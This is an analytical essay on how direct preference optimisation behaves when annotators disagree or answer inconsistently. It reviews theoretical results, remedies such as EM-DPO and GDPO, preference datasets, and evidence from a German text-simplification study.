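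Average reward also has a drawback, because it gives more weight to people who answer consistently. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a reward difference from how predictably someone chooses, so a person with a slight but consistent preference gets a large reward difference, just as someone appalled by the alternative would. If one model had to serve both the experts and the target readers in the German study, the experts would dominate the average because they answered far more consistently.

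### A compromise that nobody much wants

Another example from Shirali and colleagues, closer to text simplification, involves three equally common types of user who read summaries. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C slightly prefers a medium length. The table shows each type's rewards and the Borda counts, assuming developers sample all three lengths equally often.

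| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

DPO ranks the medium summary first, although no type strongly favours it and it has the lowest average reward. It ranks first because it is almost everybody's second choice. Types A and C prefer it to the short summary, and types B and C prefer it to the long one.

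The Borda counts are so close that the ranking hardly matters. The pattern of the group's labels would matter more for the German study. Type A users choose the long summary over the medium one 95% of the time, so individual users are quite predictable. But the group chooses the medium summary over either of the others only 50.3% of the time. A pooled model that had learned everything there was to learn would therefore have a win rate of about half on these pairs, and two randomly chosen users would agree no more often than chance. Gao and colleagues found the same combination of predictable individuals and an evenly split group among target readers.

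The theory fits their other results less well. With unlimited labels from the three types and $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO would change the odds between a medium and a short summary by a factor of only 1.14, so the model would stay close to its reference. But training on target readers' labels changed two of the three models considerably, and apparently for the worse. Because the labels were limited, the models may have fitted chance patterns, such as which reader happened to label which pair. Preference diversity could have made this worse, but so would inconsistent answers.

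### The ranking depends on what people compared

Under Borda count, an output's score depends on which alternatives it is compared with, so developers collecting labels can change what DPO learns by changing those alternatives, even if people's preferences stay the same.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types and three outputs. Type A gives the outputs rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second output has the highest average reward (5, against 4.5 and 4). The first two outputs are almost tied in direct comparisons, with the second winning 50.2% of the time, so their results against the third output can decide the ranking. The first beats the third 57% of the time, and the second beats it 52% of the time. DPO ranks the second output highest if the third makes up 2% of the sample, but ranks the first highest if the third makes up 4%.

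To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated each political group's rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer for 136 of those. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. On the question about buying an electric car, the top answer by Borda count was not the top answer for any of the three groups.

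The 20% comes from survey answers with estimated rewards, so it does not estimate how often DPO goes wrong with real texts. Still, the people who built the German dataset picked its pairs by hand, which gave it its own sampling distribution. Even with unlimited labels, DPO would have learned which texts did well against the other texts these people had selected.

### Why more labels of the same kind would not help

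Shirali and colleagues prove that collecting more anonymous labels cannot recover the different types of user that pooled labels hide. Even with only two types and two outputs, no method can reliably learn which output has the higher average reward, however many comparisons it receives. This is because a minority that dislikes an output can produce nearly the same pooled choices as one that finds it offensive. If something else also changes, such as the size of the minority, the pooled choices can be exactly the same.

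Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when it is possible to identify the types of people in a population from their choices. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of an output's features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between people. They also assume that there are infinitely many people and that each makes one choice between two outputs.

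Even this much data cannot identify the types. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights. If the first half chooses an output with probability 0.9, the second half chooses it with probability 0.1, so the population splits evenly. This happens for every pair of outputs, whatever the weights are. The data therefore look the same whether the two halves have strong opposite preferences, weak opposite preferences, or no preferences at all.

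In theory, offering three outputs instead of two makes it possible to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If half the population gives outputs A, B and C the rewards 3, 0 and −3, and the other half gives them −3, 0 and 3, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people pick their favourite of the three, A and C each get about 48% of the choices, and B gets about 5% because neither half prefers it. If everyone were indifferent, each output would get a third.

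Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics, where researchers use similar models to study what consumers buy. The theorem requires that outputs vary enough in every feature and that people's tastes are unrelated to which outputs they see. It also relies on the weighted-sum reward, which is a simplification for something as complicated as text.

Many varied pairwise choices by the same person can also identify that person's weights. The number of choices needed grows with the number of features, and the proof assumes that the probability of each choice is known, not just a single answer. The German study is closest to this case, since it recorded who gave each label and collected about 250 labels from each target reader. That might be enough to estimate whether a reader likes short sentences and common words, if the reader answers fairly consistently, but it is far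 too little to estimate the reader's preferences on all the ways two texts can differ.

The impossibility results apply to the way Gao and colleagues trained their models, because pooled training discards the annotators' identities. Researchers could still try to identify different types of reader from the dataset, so the results don't fully apply to it.

### Training a model for each hidden type

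The most direct remedy is to look for the types and give each its own model. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with EM-DPO, short for expectation-maximisation DPO. It starts with several copies of the fine-tuned model, one for each supposed type, and alternates between two steps:

1. For each annotator, it calculates how probable that person's labels would be under each copy. This gives the probability that the annotator belongs to each type.
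2. It trains every copy with DPO on everybody's labels, but weights each label by the probability that its annotator belongs to that copy's type.

An annotator whose preferences fit one copy of the model slightly better counts slightly more in that copy's training. This makes the copies more different, so the next round of assignments is clearer. Developers don't need to know any annotator's type in advance, but they do have to choose the number of types.

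Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated annotators. In one test, each annotator had one of three invented personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator made only one choice, picking the phrase that suited them best from a personality dataset. The table shows how often the resulting models ranked held-out phrases correctly for each personality.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
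|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled DPO model | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two phrases | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three phrases | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Separate DPO models, true types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

The results match the theory. The pooled model served the third personality best and did barely better than guessing for the opposed pair. EM-DPO hardly improved on it with choices between two phrases. With choices among three, EM-DPO raised accuracy for the opposed personalities by five to seven percentage points and lowered it slightly for the third personality. This was still far below what DPO achieved when given the types and plenty of data, so a method can fall well short in practice even when the types are identifiable in principle.

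A second test used simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each answered 32 opinion questions, with answers distributed as in national polls. EM-DPO produced larger reward margins than pooled DPO, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, averaging 0.735 across the four countries compared with 0.730. The comparison also favours EM-DPO, because each country's score comes from whichever EM-DPO model had the largest reward margin for that country, while pooled DPO had only one model.

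### Finding one fair model

Many services can't tell which type a new user belongs to, so they need a single model. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the EM-DPO models by minimising the largest of any type's regret. A type's regret is the reward it loses by getting the shared model instead of its own. Their method trains a shared model on all the labels, measures each type's regret, gives more weight to the labels of the types with the highest regret, and repeats.

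This reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with pooled DPO to 1.73 on the opinion questions, but only from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. These regrets are calculated from the implicit rewards of the EM-DPO models, so they are only as accurate as those models' estimates of what each type of user prefers, and nobody asked real users whether they felt better served.

When developers already know each annotator's group, they can skip the search for types. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) calculates the DPO loss separately for each group and minimises the largest. Since protecting the worst-off group can lower performance for everyone else, it also offers an adjustable mixture:

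$$(1-\chi)\sum_{g} \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) \;+\; \chi \max_{g}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ contains the labels of group $g$, and $\mu_g$ is that group's weight in the average. The objective is a weighted average of the groups' losses when $\chi$ is 0, and it depends only on the group with the highest loss when $\chi$ is 1.

Minimising the largest group loss could work poorly when one group is like the target readers. A group that answers at random has an average loss of at least 0.69, the value before any training, and fitting another group's preferences on the same pairs raises that loss. In the extreme case, minimising the largest loss would leave the model at its starting point and ignore the consistent group's preferences. Using regret instead avoids this problem, because people with no preferences have no regret under any model. But it requires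 a good estimate of what each group wants, which is hard to get from erratic labels.

### Reproducing the spread of opinion

A single model could also vary its outputs to reflect the range of views in the group. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, first examined how ordinary DPO affects minority views, using preference pairs built from opinion polls. During training, the reward margin rose for pairs in which the chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling when the chosen response expressed the least common one. This happened in both models they trained, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B.

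When people disagree about which of two responses is better, a model trained on their pooled choices can hardly avoid favouring the majority. If 70% choose one response and 30% choose the other, the pooled loss is smallest when the majority's margin is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which makes the minority's margin −0.85. The experiment confirms that this happens in real language models, but any method that assigns one reward per output would give much the same result.

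Yao and colleagues propose Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which splits the writing of an answer into two stages. The model first states a belief, a position on the question such as "somewhat good job", and then writes a response that expresses it. The training loss has one term for each stage. The first moves the probability of each belief towards its share in the group. The second applies the DPO loss within a given belief, so that the model learns to prefer responses that match it. This keeps people with opposite opinions from pushing the same probabilities in opposite directions.

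They measured the result by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of beliefs and the group's, which is zero when the two are identical. On US opinion data, DPO moved Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 Large further from public opinion than they were after supervised fine-tuning alone, while GDPO moved them closer. Pythia-2.8B had a distance of 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after GDPO. For GPT-2 Large, the figures were 0.261, 0.385 and 0.188. The three methods ranked in the same order on data from Pakistan and South Africa, and on Amazon film reviews, where the belief was a star rating.

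GDPO needs data in which somebody has recorded or inferred the belief behind each response, as well as a separate model for each group. It also solves a problem that a simplification service may not have. A model that simulates public opinion should express minority views some of the time, but a reader who wants short sentences gains little from a model that writes them a third of the time because a third of readers like them.

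*FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, takes a more cautious approach. It combines several people's ratings of a pair of responses into a number between 0 and 1 and trains the model to match that number instead of a firm choice. On contested pairs the number is close to one half, so the model learns to favour neither response strongly. This prevents overconfidence, but gives none of the opposed groups what it wants.

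### The price of getting the average right

Shirali and colleagues propose two corrections to make DPO optimise average reward. The less demanding one only requires developers to know that certain pairs of labels came from the same person. Developers use these pairs to estimate how much the reward difference between two outputs varies from person to person, then add a term for this variation to the DPO loss. In a small simulated environment with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured the compromise in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the outputs with the highest average reward. The correction is an approximation, so even unlimited data would not make it exact.

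The other correction is exact, but it needs a label from every type on every pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The summary example shows why this works. All three types choose the medium summary over the short one about 2.5% of the time, and all three choose the short one about 6.9% of the time. The short summary therefore wins 73% of the unanimous cases, and the method correctly ranks it above the medium one. People with strong preferences rarely choose against them, so they have more influence over which unanimous outcomes occur. The drawback is that the method discards 91% of the comparisons in this example.

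Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss that leads to the model with the highest average reward must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The proof covers direct methods like DPO, whose loss depends on the texts only through the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give them. If each of the twelve target readers were a separate type, and each was equally likely to prefer either text independently of the others, they would be unanimous on about one pair in 2,048. The German dataset has 3,009 pairs, so perhaps one or two would be usable, and only if all twelve readers had labelled every pair.

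Developers can avoid this limit by fitting a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging the rewards, relabelling the pairs to match the average, and then running DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data, but it requires the reward models that DPO was meant to avoid, and developers must still know every user's type.

In their largest test, Shirali and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on chatbot answers labelled by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium answers respectively. Pooled DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the exact correction raised this to 71.7%. A separate reward model trained on the pooled labels reached 89.6%. Accounting for the differences between users therefore improved agreement by about four percentage points, while using a reward model instead of DPO improved it by about 22. This lends some support to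 the view that the learning method is at fault.

The next table compares what developers must know in order to use each remedy.

| Remedy | What developers must know about the annotators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | Which labels came from the same person, or each person's choice among three or more outputs | One model per inferred type |
| Smallest maximum regret | The same, plus the types that EM-DPO inferred | One shared model |
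| Group-robust DPO | Each annotator's group | One shared model |
| GDPO | The belief behind each response and how common it is in the group | One model per group, with varied outputs |
| Soft labels | Several people's ratings of each pair | One shared model that is less certain on contested pairs |
| Approximate correction | That some pairs of labels came from the same person | One shared model |
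| Exact correction | Every type's answer on every pair | One shared model |

The German dataset as it stands would support the first two remedies and the approximate correction. The other remedies would require either extra labels or a decision about which readers to group together.

### How far real users differ

This matters little unless real users want different things, and two widely used datasets suggest that they often disagree about chatbot answers. According to Pan and colleagues, annotators disagreed on 39% of the examples in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, with a kappa of 0.268. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, the figures were 24% and 0.389. Annotators disagreed about how long or detailed an answer should be, how to interpret vague requests, and whether the model was right to refuse. These kappas overlap with the levels of agreement between experts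 in the German study, and DPO did learn something from those experts' labels, so agreement at this level evidently doesn't make pooled training useless.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to study differences between people. It covers 1,500 participants from many countries, including samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and how they wanted a model to behave, then rated its responses, and the dataset links every rating to a participant's profile. The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes a good response, and they sought out value-laden and culturally controversial topics. PRISM is therefore useful for studying conflict over values, but it would exaggerate how much people disagree about, say, whether a sentence is easy to read.

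Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses a different weakness in preference data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces it, argues that a language model's answers to the same prompt are usually too alike to reveal what people want. If every answer takes the same approach, people who would prefer another cannot show it. The researchers therefore generated sets of deliberately varied answers, and they report that this made diverse preferences easier to learn. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same choice.

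That argument raises a problem for the German study, in which target readers sometimes found the two texts too similar to choose between easily. If the readers had different tastes, such pairs would have given them few chances to show it. The study's labels could therefore understate how much readers' preferences differ, or reflect little preference of any kind.

In *Group Preference Alignment* (2025), Mondal, Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Maryland looked for differences between groups in ordinary chatbot use instead of asking people to label pairs of responses. They took thousands of conversations from Microsoft Copilot and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They used a classifier to sort users who asked about programming into experts and novices, and location data to sort those who wanted creative writing help by country. GPT-4o then judged from users'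 replies whether they were satisfied, inferred what they had wanted, and summarised how the groups differed.

Experts and novices differed most in how much detail and specificity they expected and in how they wanted a response to handle errors. They differed little in how much they wanted examples or visual aids. When the researchers shuffled the expert and novice labels at random, the procedure found fewer valid differences for most kinds of request, so the original differences were not simply a product of splitting users into two groups.

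The researchers also wrote instructions based on the preferences of Indian users and tried them on prompts from other countries. Instructions based on the local group's own preferences beat these in 58% of comparisons on American prompts and 60.8% on Chinese ones. With about 50 prompts per country, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. GPT-4o judged these comparisons by playing the part of a user from each group. A handful of human annotators agreed with its choices 68.5% to 81.2% of the time, depending on the group.

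Together, these sources make it very likely that users differ in ways that matter to a chatbot, but they provide less evidence on whether members of one narrow group differ on one narrow task. Experts and novices can want different things from a programming assistant while novices largely agree among themselves, and a pooled model for novices would then work well. Gao and colleagues had already trained separate models for experts and target readers, so preference diversity can explain the target readers' result only if those readers disagree among themselves.

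The best evidence of conflict within a group in the German study comes from expert ea02, who answered most consistently but still preferred the reference models. One would expect this if the preferences of three colleagues with somewhat different tastes had outweighed ea02's firm preferences.

### The assumption of stable preferences

The whole case depends on each person having stable preferences. In the proofs, each type of user has a fixed reward function. People may still answer differently on different occasions, but only to the extent that the two outputs have similar rewards for them. The experiments simulate annotators in the same way. Mondal and colleagues list the stability of each group's preferences among the assumptions that may not hold.

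The remedies become less reliable when answers are unstable for reasons other than taste, such as fatigue or a habit of pressing one button. EM-DPO assigns annotators to types based on patterns in their choices, and it returns as many models as developers request even if those patterns are accidental. The approximate correction could treat differences in how careless annotators are as differences in taste.

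Target readers' agreement with one another was near zero, as it would be if they had firm but opposed tastes. But when they saw a pair again, they chose the same text only slightly more often than if they had been guessing. Firm tastes would have led them to choose the same text both times, at least when the two texts differed in a way they cared about.

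## The view that many answers do not record stable preferences

Perhaps many of the target readers in the German study answered inconsistently because they had no settled preference between the two texts. In that case there was little for DPO to learn, however well it handles people who disagree.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have put great effort into combining people's labels and much less into checking whether those labels record preferences. They say this check has to come first, because its result determines which methods make sense.

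### What a label takes for granted

Training on people's choices depends on three assumptions: each person has a preference between the two outputs, the task records it, and combining many answers recovers something worth learning. Work on diverse users mostly challenges the third assumption, while Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two.

On this view, annotator $a$'s underlying preference on item $x$ is $\theta_a^x$, which can be 0, 1 or $\varnothing$ (no preference). Researchers see only an answer $r_a(x,c)$, which also depends on the conditions $c$, such as the time, the wording and the order of the options. An interface with two buttons records a 0 or a 1 even when the annotator has no preference, so a single answer can't show whether a preference exists. The only way to find out is to change the conditions and check whether the answer stays the same.

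This argument holds whatever the share of empty answers is. It applies to the German training data, where most pairs had one label from each group, and nobody can tell whether any one of those labels recorded a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues limit their argument to judgements that are unfamiliar, ambiguous or bound up with values. They accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one output is clearly better than the other. Choosing the easier of two German news sentences doesn't involve values, but the task may well be unfamiliar, and the two sentences were often nearly equally easy.

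### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types, using sixty years of research on surveys and decisions.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from somebody who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers correlated only weakly with the answers they gave to the same question at another time. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway because they want to cooperate or fear seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the distribution of answers a lot.

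A *constructed preference* is a preference that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In experiments from 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people would choose one option and then give the rejected one a higher number on a scale. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. A reader of simplified texts might similarly judge them by sentence length on Monday and by one familiar word on Thursday. Both considerations are real, so such answers carry some information.

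A *measurement artefact* arises when the task goes wrong, such as when an annotator misreads an output or misunderstands the question. Annotators can also interpret the same question differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. An annotator who always applies the same unusual meaning will look reliable, so repeating items cannot reveal the difference in interpretation.

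A *genuine preference*, even a weak one, stays the same over time and across different wordings of the question, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do.

| Type of answer | Test | Advice from Ghafouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeat the same item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
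| Measurement artefact | Vary the order of the options, look for high scores given to obvious failures, and interview annotators | Repair the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The answer passes the other tests | Train on it, with methods for diverse preferences where people differ |

The tests separate the types less cleanly than the table suggests. Someone with no preference and someone with a very unstable one will both fail a repeat test, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the two can look identical. They distinguish them by content, calling a response a non-attitude if they can't think of any reason to prefer one answer. This is risky when the researcher and the annotator read very differently. Two texts that seem equally easy to a linguist may not be equally easy for a reader who stumbles over a word in one of them.

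### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to measure inconsistency. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Neither dataset includes planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-duplicate prompts. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and measured the similarity of two lists on a scale where 1 means identical. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

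By this criterion, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same prompt and response. In the rest, people scored different responses, nearly always to the same prompt, and may have liked one better.

An appendix gives a much larger count for PRISM of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of which are inconsistent. The rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the threshold is 0.60 or 1.00. If these pairs were the same question asked twice, inconsistency should become rarer as the match gets closer. The flat rate suggests that many pairs are different responses to one prompt, which are common in PRISM because up to four models answer each opening prompt. The claim that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores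 on 56.4% of similar pairs seems to rest on this larger count, so it is weak evidence of unstable preferences.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt asked for something worse, so a careful annotator should rate the two prompts differently. About two thirds of the 240 "inconsistencies" come from those four pairs.

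The three pairs of equivalent prompts are more informative. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Large differences were much more common for the reactor prompts (24.2%) than for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5.0%). Wording evidently affects some people's judgements, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often.

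Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted by hand the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model all matched. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another, a person gave 87 and 54 to a response that declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. The researchers classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. This is little evidence about the annotators, since the researchers used the content to decide what counted as a non-attitude.

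The answers in these 44 cases may not come from different occasions. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, people rate two responses from the same model at each turn after the first. In short exchanges, the model can easily produce the same text twice, and someone who sees two identical responses together may not bother to score both. Four of the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which would fit a slider left in the middle, though this is only a guess.

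### What removing inconsistent annotators changed

According to one paper's abstract, removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The underlying analysis, which uses PluriHarms, supports smaller effects.

The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. The overall average lies about midway between the two halves' averages, so removing the less consistent half would move it by roughly 6.6 points.

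Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view as the verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11 (7%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Some of the 17 might also have changed with any random half of the annotators, because Li and colleagues chose nearly two thirds of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where verdicts change easily.

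A deeper problem is that this part of the analysis doesn't use repeated or reworded items. It measures inconsistency by a ratio:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)]}$$

The numerator is the variance of annotator $a$'s ratings for all prompts on a theme $t$, such as privacy. The denominator is the variance expected from equally large random sets of the same person's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

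But Li and colleagues built the dataset so that prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. An annotator might rate five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from an innocent question to a request for help with stalking. If this person's ratings vary as much on other themes, the ratio will be about 1, and careful judgement will be mistaken for a lack of opinion. Another annotator, who gives 60 to every prompt about privacy and 95 to every prompt about children, will have a ratio near 0 and appear very consistent.

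The same flaw could explain why annotators with low ratios gave higher harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Annotators who react to the theme as a whole will rate its mild prompts as harmful too, which raises their average and lowers their ratio. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that inconsistency biases harm judgements in one direction, although Ghafouri and colleagues take it as evidence of this.

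Their data are therefore much weaker than their argument. The German study tested stability more directly by showing people the same pairs twice, and the low self-agreement it found among target readers is better evidence for their position than anything in PRISM or PluriHarms. But the four readers who judged the finished models chose against DPO more often than guessing would explain, so at least some of the readers' choices must have reflected a preference.

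### The case for treating inconsistency as noise

Many researchers would answer that statistical models already allow for inconsistent people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses text A over text B 75% of the time has a modest preference for A, equal to a reward difference of about 1.1. This person would give the same answer to the pair twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Over many such pairs, with the favoured text equally often on either side, kappa would be only 0.25. Yet three in four labels would match the person's preference, and a model would learn that preference from enough of them.

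Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for people weighing real considerations that sometimes point the other way. But they object that the model treats people the same way when they have no preference or are reacting to something it should not learn, such as a turn of phrase or the order of the options.

Random guesses and reactions to wording affect DPO differently. A person with no preference, who sees the texts in random order, picks each about half the time. These labels pull the texts' implicit rewards together but favour neither text. If guessing were equally common on every pair, DPO would still rank the outputs correctly given unlimited data. However, guessing means that developers need more labels, and a model trained on only about 2,400 may fit chance patterns instead. Reactions to wording are worse, because more data makes them easier to learn. If readers tend to pick whichever text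 contains a striking word, DPO will teach the model to use striking words.

A more sophisticated version of the reply would give each annotator a reliability parameter, or each item its own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the types of answer need different remedies, and that a single scale of noise can't distinguish an uninformative answer from one that is informative only under a particular wording. This seems right. They also claim that such models would fail to capture the bias towards permissive judgements, but this claim depends on the questionable ratio.

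Proponents of this view consider the possibility that annotators weren't paying attention, but reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and framing of the prompt. They answer the complaint that checking for inconsistency is too expensive by pointing out that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job adds about $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to synthetic data and rewards that a computer can verify. They also leave open how common these problems are in practice and whether they make the resulting models worse.

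Another reply is that anyone will choose inconsistently between two responses they like almost equally, as the Bradley–Terry model itself predicts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of disagreement between annotators, accounts for this by using labels that record how strongly people prefer a response. It counts a disagreement only if at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. The German labels do not record strength of preference.

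The similarity of the paired texts can't fully explain the German result, since the experts labelled the same pairs and were far more consistent. But how similar two texts seem depends on the reader. An expert may notice that one text splits a sentence more elegantly, while a reader who understands both has no reason to favour either. If that reader chose at random, the choice would be a non-attitude in the sense of Ghafouri and colleagues, but either text would suit them, which would make the service's task easier.

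### Whether experts are more reliable because of their training

The German team suggested lack of training as one cause. A good test would have trained and untrained people label the same material, without the other differences between the German groups.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes the MultiPref dataset as 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses, each labelled by two experts and two ordinary crowd workers from a pool of 227 annotators. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject.

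In the August 2026 preprint *Whose Gold?*, Jha compared labels from experts and crowd workers. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

These numbers imply that the two crowd workers agreed with each other about 55% of the time on pairs where the two experts agreed. That doesn't suggest a large gap in reliability, though the crowd workers' agreement may well be lower across all pairs. The experts, who had graduate degrees, were still far from consensus.

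Chance could produce the 9.2% of reversals even if experts and lay users wanted the same things. Suppose two experts and two crowd workers all guess between two responses. Both groups will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and in half of those cases they will pick opposite winners. If about 18% of the 2,885 pairs were toss-ups on which both groups happened to be unanimous, guessing alone would produce the 9.2%. Jha also compared the creators of MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, with the experts they recruited. These groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, so two sets of knowledgeable people conflicted almost as often as experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref.

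MultiPref can't settle the question for the German study, because its experts knew the prompt's subject, while the German experts had been trained in the task. Jha's analysis also compares people with one another, whereas the striking gap in the German study was in how often people agreed with themselves.

In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), annotators judged how difficult expressions are for language learners. Even experts in the European language levels seldom assigned exactly the same level. The study also compared each expert's direct labels with the ranking implied by that expert's answers in a crowdsourcing task. One expert was very consistent across the two methods, but results for the others were mixed, and the study concludes that changing the method changes how an expert reasons. This is what one would expect if the experts, though well trained,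 constructed their preferences as they answered.

### Does instruction uncover a preference or supply one?

Instruction does seem to make people agree more. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowd workers compared responses to people's concerns about vaccines. Before the second round of labelling, the researchers gave workers a tutorial and then a three-question entrance exam, and agreement was much higher than in the first round. But experts had set the correct answers to the exam, and the researchers excluded anyone who got a question wrong. The rise could therefore come from the tutorial or from excluding people who saw things differently.

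Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds, clear instructions and short sessions to reduce noise. These are sensible, but they don't show how much practice raises self-agreement. To measure that, researchers would need to give the same people the same items before and after instruction. Measuring agreement between people isn't enough, because it can rise when people follow a shared rule, even if nobody's own preference is any clearer.

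Kraus and Kroll warn that labels can be reliable without representing what the public thinks. They recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting annotators to agree, and succeeded, but the resulting labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. Few viewers would accept that grouping.

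The kind of training target readers get matters a great deal. Practice with the task might use pairs in which one text is plainly unreadable, so that people learn what each button does and that they can trust their own judgement. Training in criteria would teach them that short sentences are better than long ones, or that a good simplification keeps every fact. The German question was which text the reader understood better, and no expert can answer that for somebody else. A reader who has learned to count words will give stable answers, but they will reflect the expert's criteria rather than the reader's own understanding.

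One can partly tell the two effects apart. If practice made each reader's answers more consistent with one another without moving them closer to the experts', it probably uncovered preferences the readers already had. If the answers also moved closer to the experts', the result would be ambiguous, because readers may have adopted the experts' criteria or may have learned to express preferences they already shared with the experts.

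### What filtering would remove

If inconsistent labels are mostly noise, developers can simply leave them out. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) developed a way to do this for ordinary chatbot users, whom developers can't easily ask the same question twice. Their system shows users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users should choose each about equally often.

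In their model, the probability that user $j$ chooses the stronger model is

$$P_j = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\,\big(\mu_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

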